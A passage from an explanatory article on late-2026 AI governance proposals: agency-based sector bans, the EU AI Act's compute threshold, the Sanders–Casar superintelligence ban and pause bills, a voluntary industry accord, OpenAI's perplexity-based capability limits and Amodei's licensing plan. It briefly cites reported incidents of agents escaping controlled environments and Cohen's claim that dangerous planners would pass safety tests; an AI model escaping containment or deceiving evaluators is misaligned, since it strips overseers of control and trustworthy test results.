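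A milder proposal, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), would bar systems above some threshold of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and the military. That would preserve more of the benefits, but it wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during development. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September 2026 ten members of the US House of Representatives called for faster action, citing incidents of agents escaping controlled environments.

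### Law and company promises in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act doesn't ban models above this threshold, but it imposes duties on their providers, such as supplying technical documentation.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 that go further than Cohen's proposal in some ways. They would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the ban covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause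 and superintelligence ban* says it covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Under either description, the ban could outlaw a highly capable system that only answers questions, which Cohen's definition would allow.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the department could adjust every year. Osogami estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 operations. Some employees of AI companies support the legislation, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it is unlikely to pass Congress. Both bills were still in committee in November, and an executive order rules out mandatory licensing of models before release.

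On 29 September, six of the companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise them only as safeguards improve. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It suggested perplexity as the measure, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits per token, so a model that loses 3 bits per token has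 a perplexity of 8. Perplexity measures prediction, so two systems could have the same perplexity even if only one pursued long-term goals. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that the plan doesn't specify who would check compliance.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. This is closer to Cohen's proposal because the state could stop a system before developers finished it. But the law would rely on tests, and Cohen's central claim is that the most dangerous planners would pass them.
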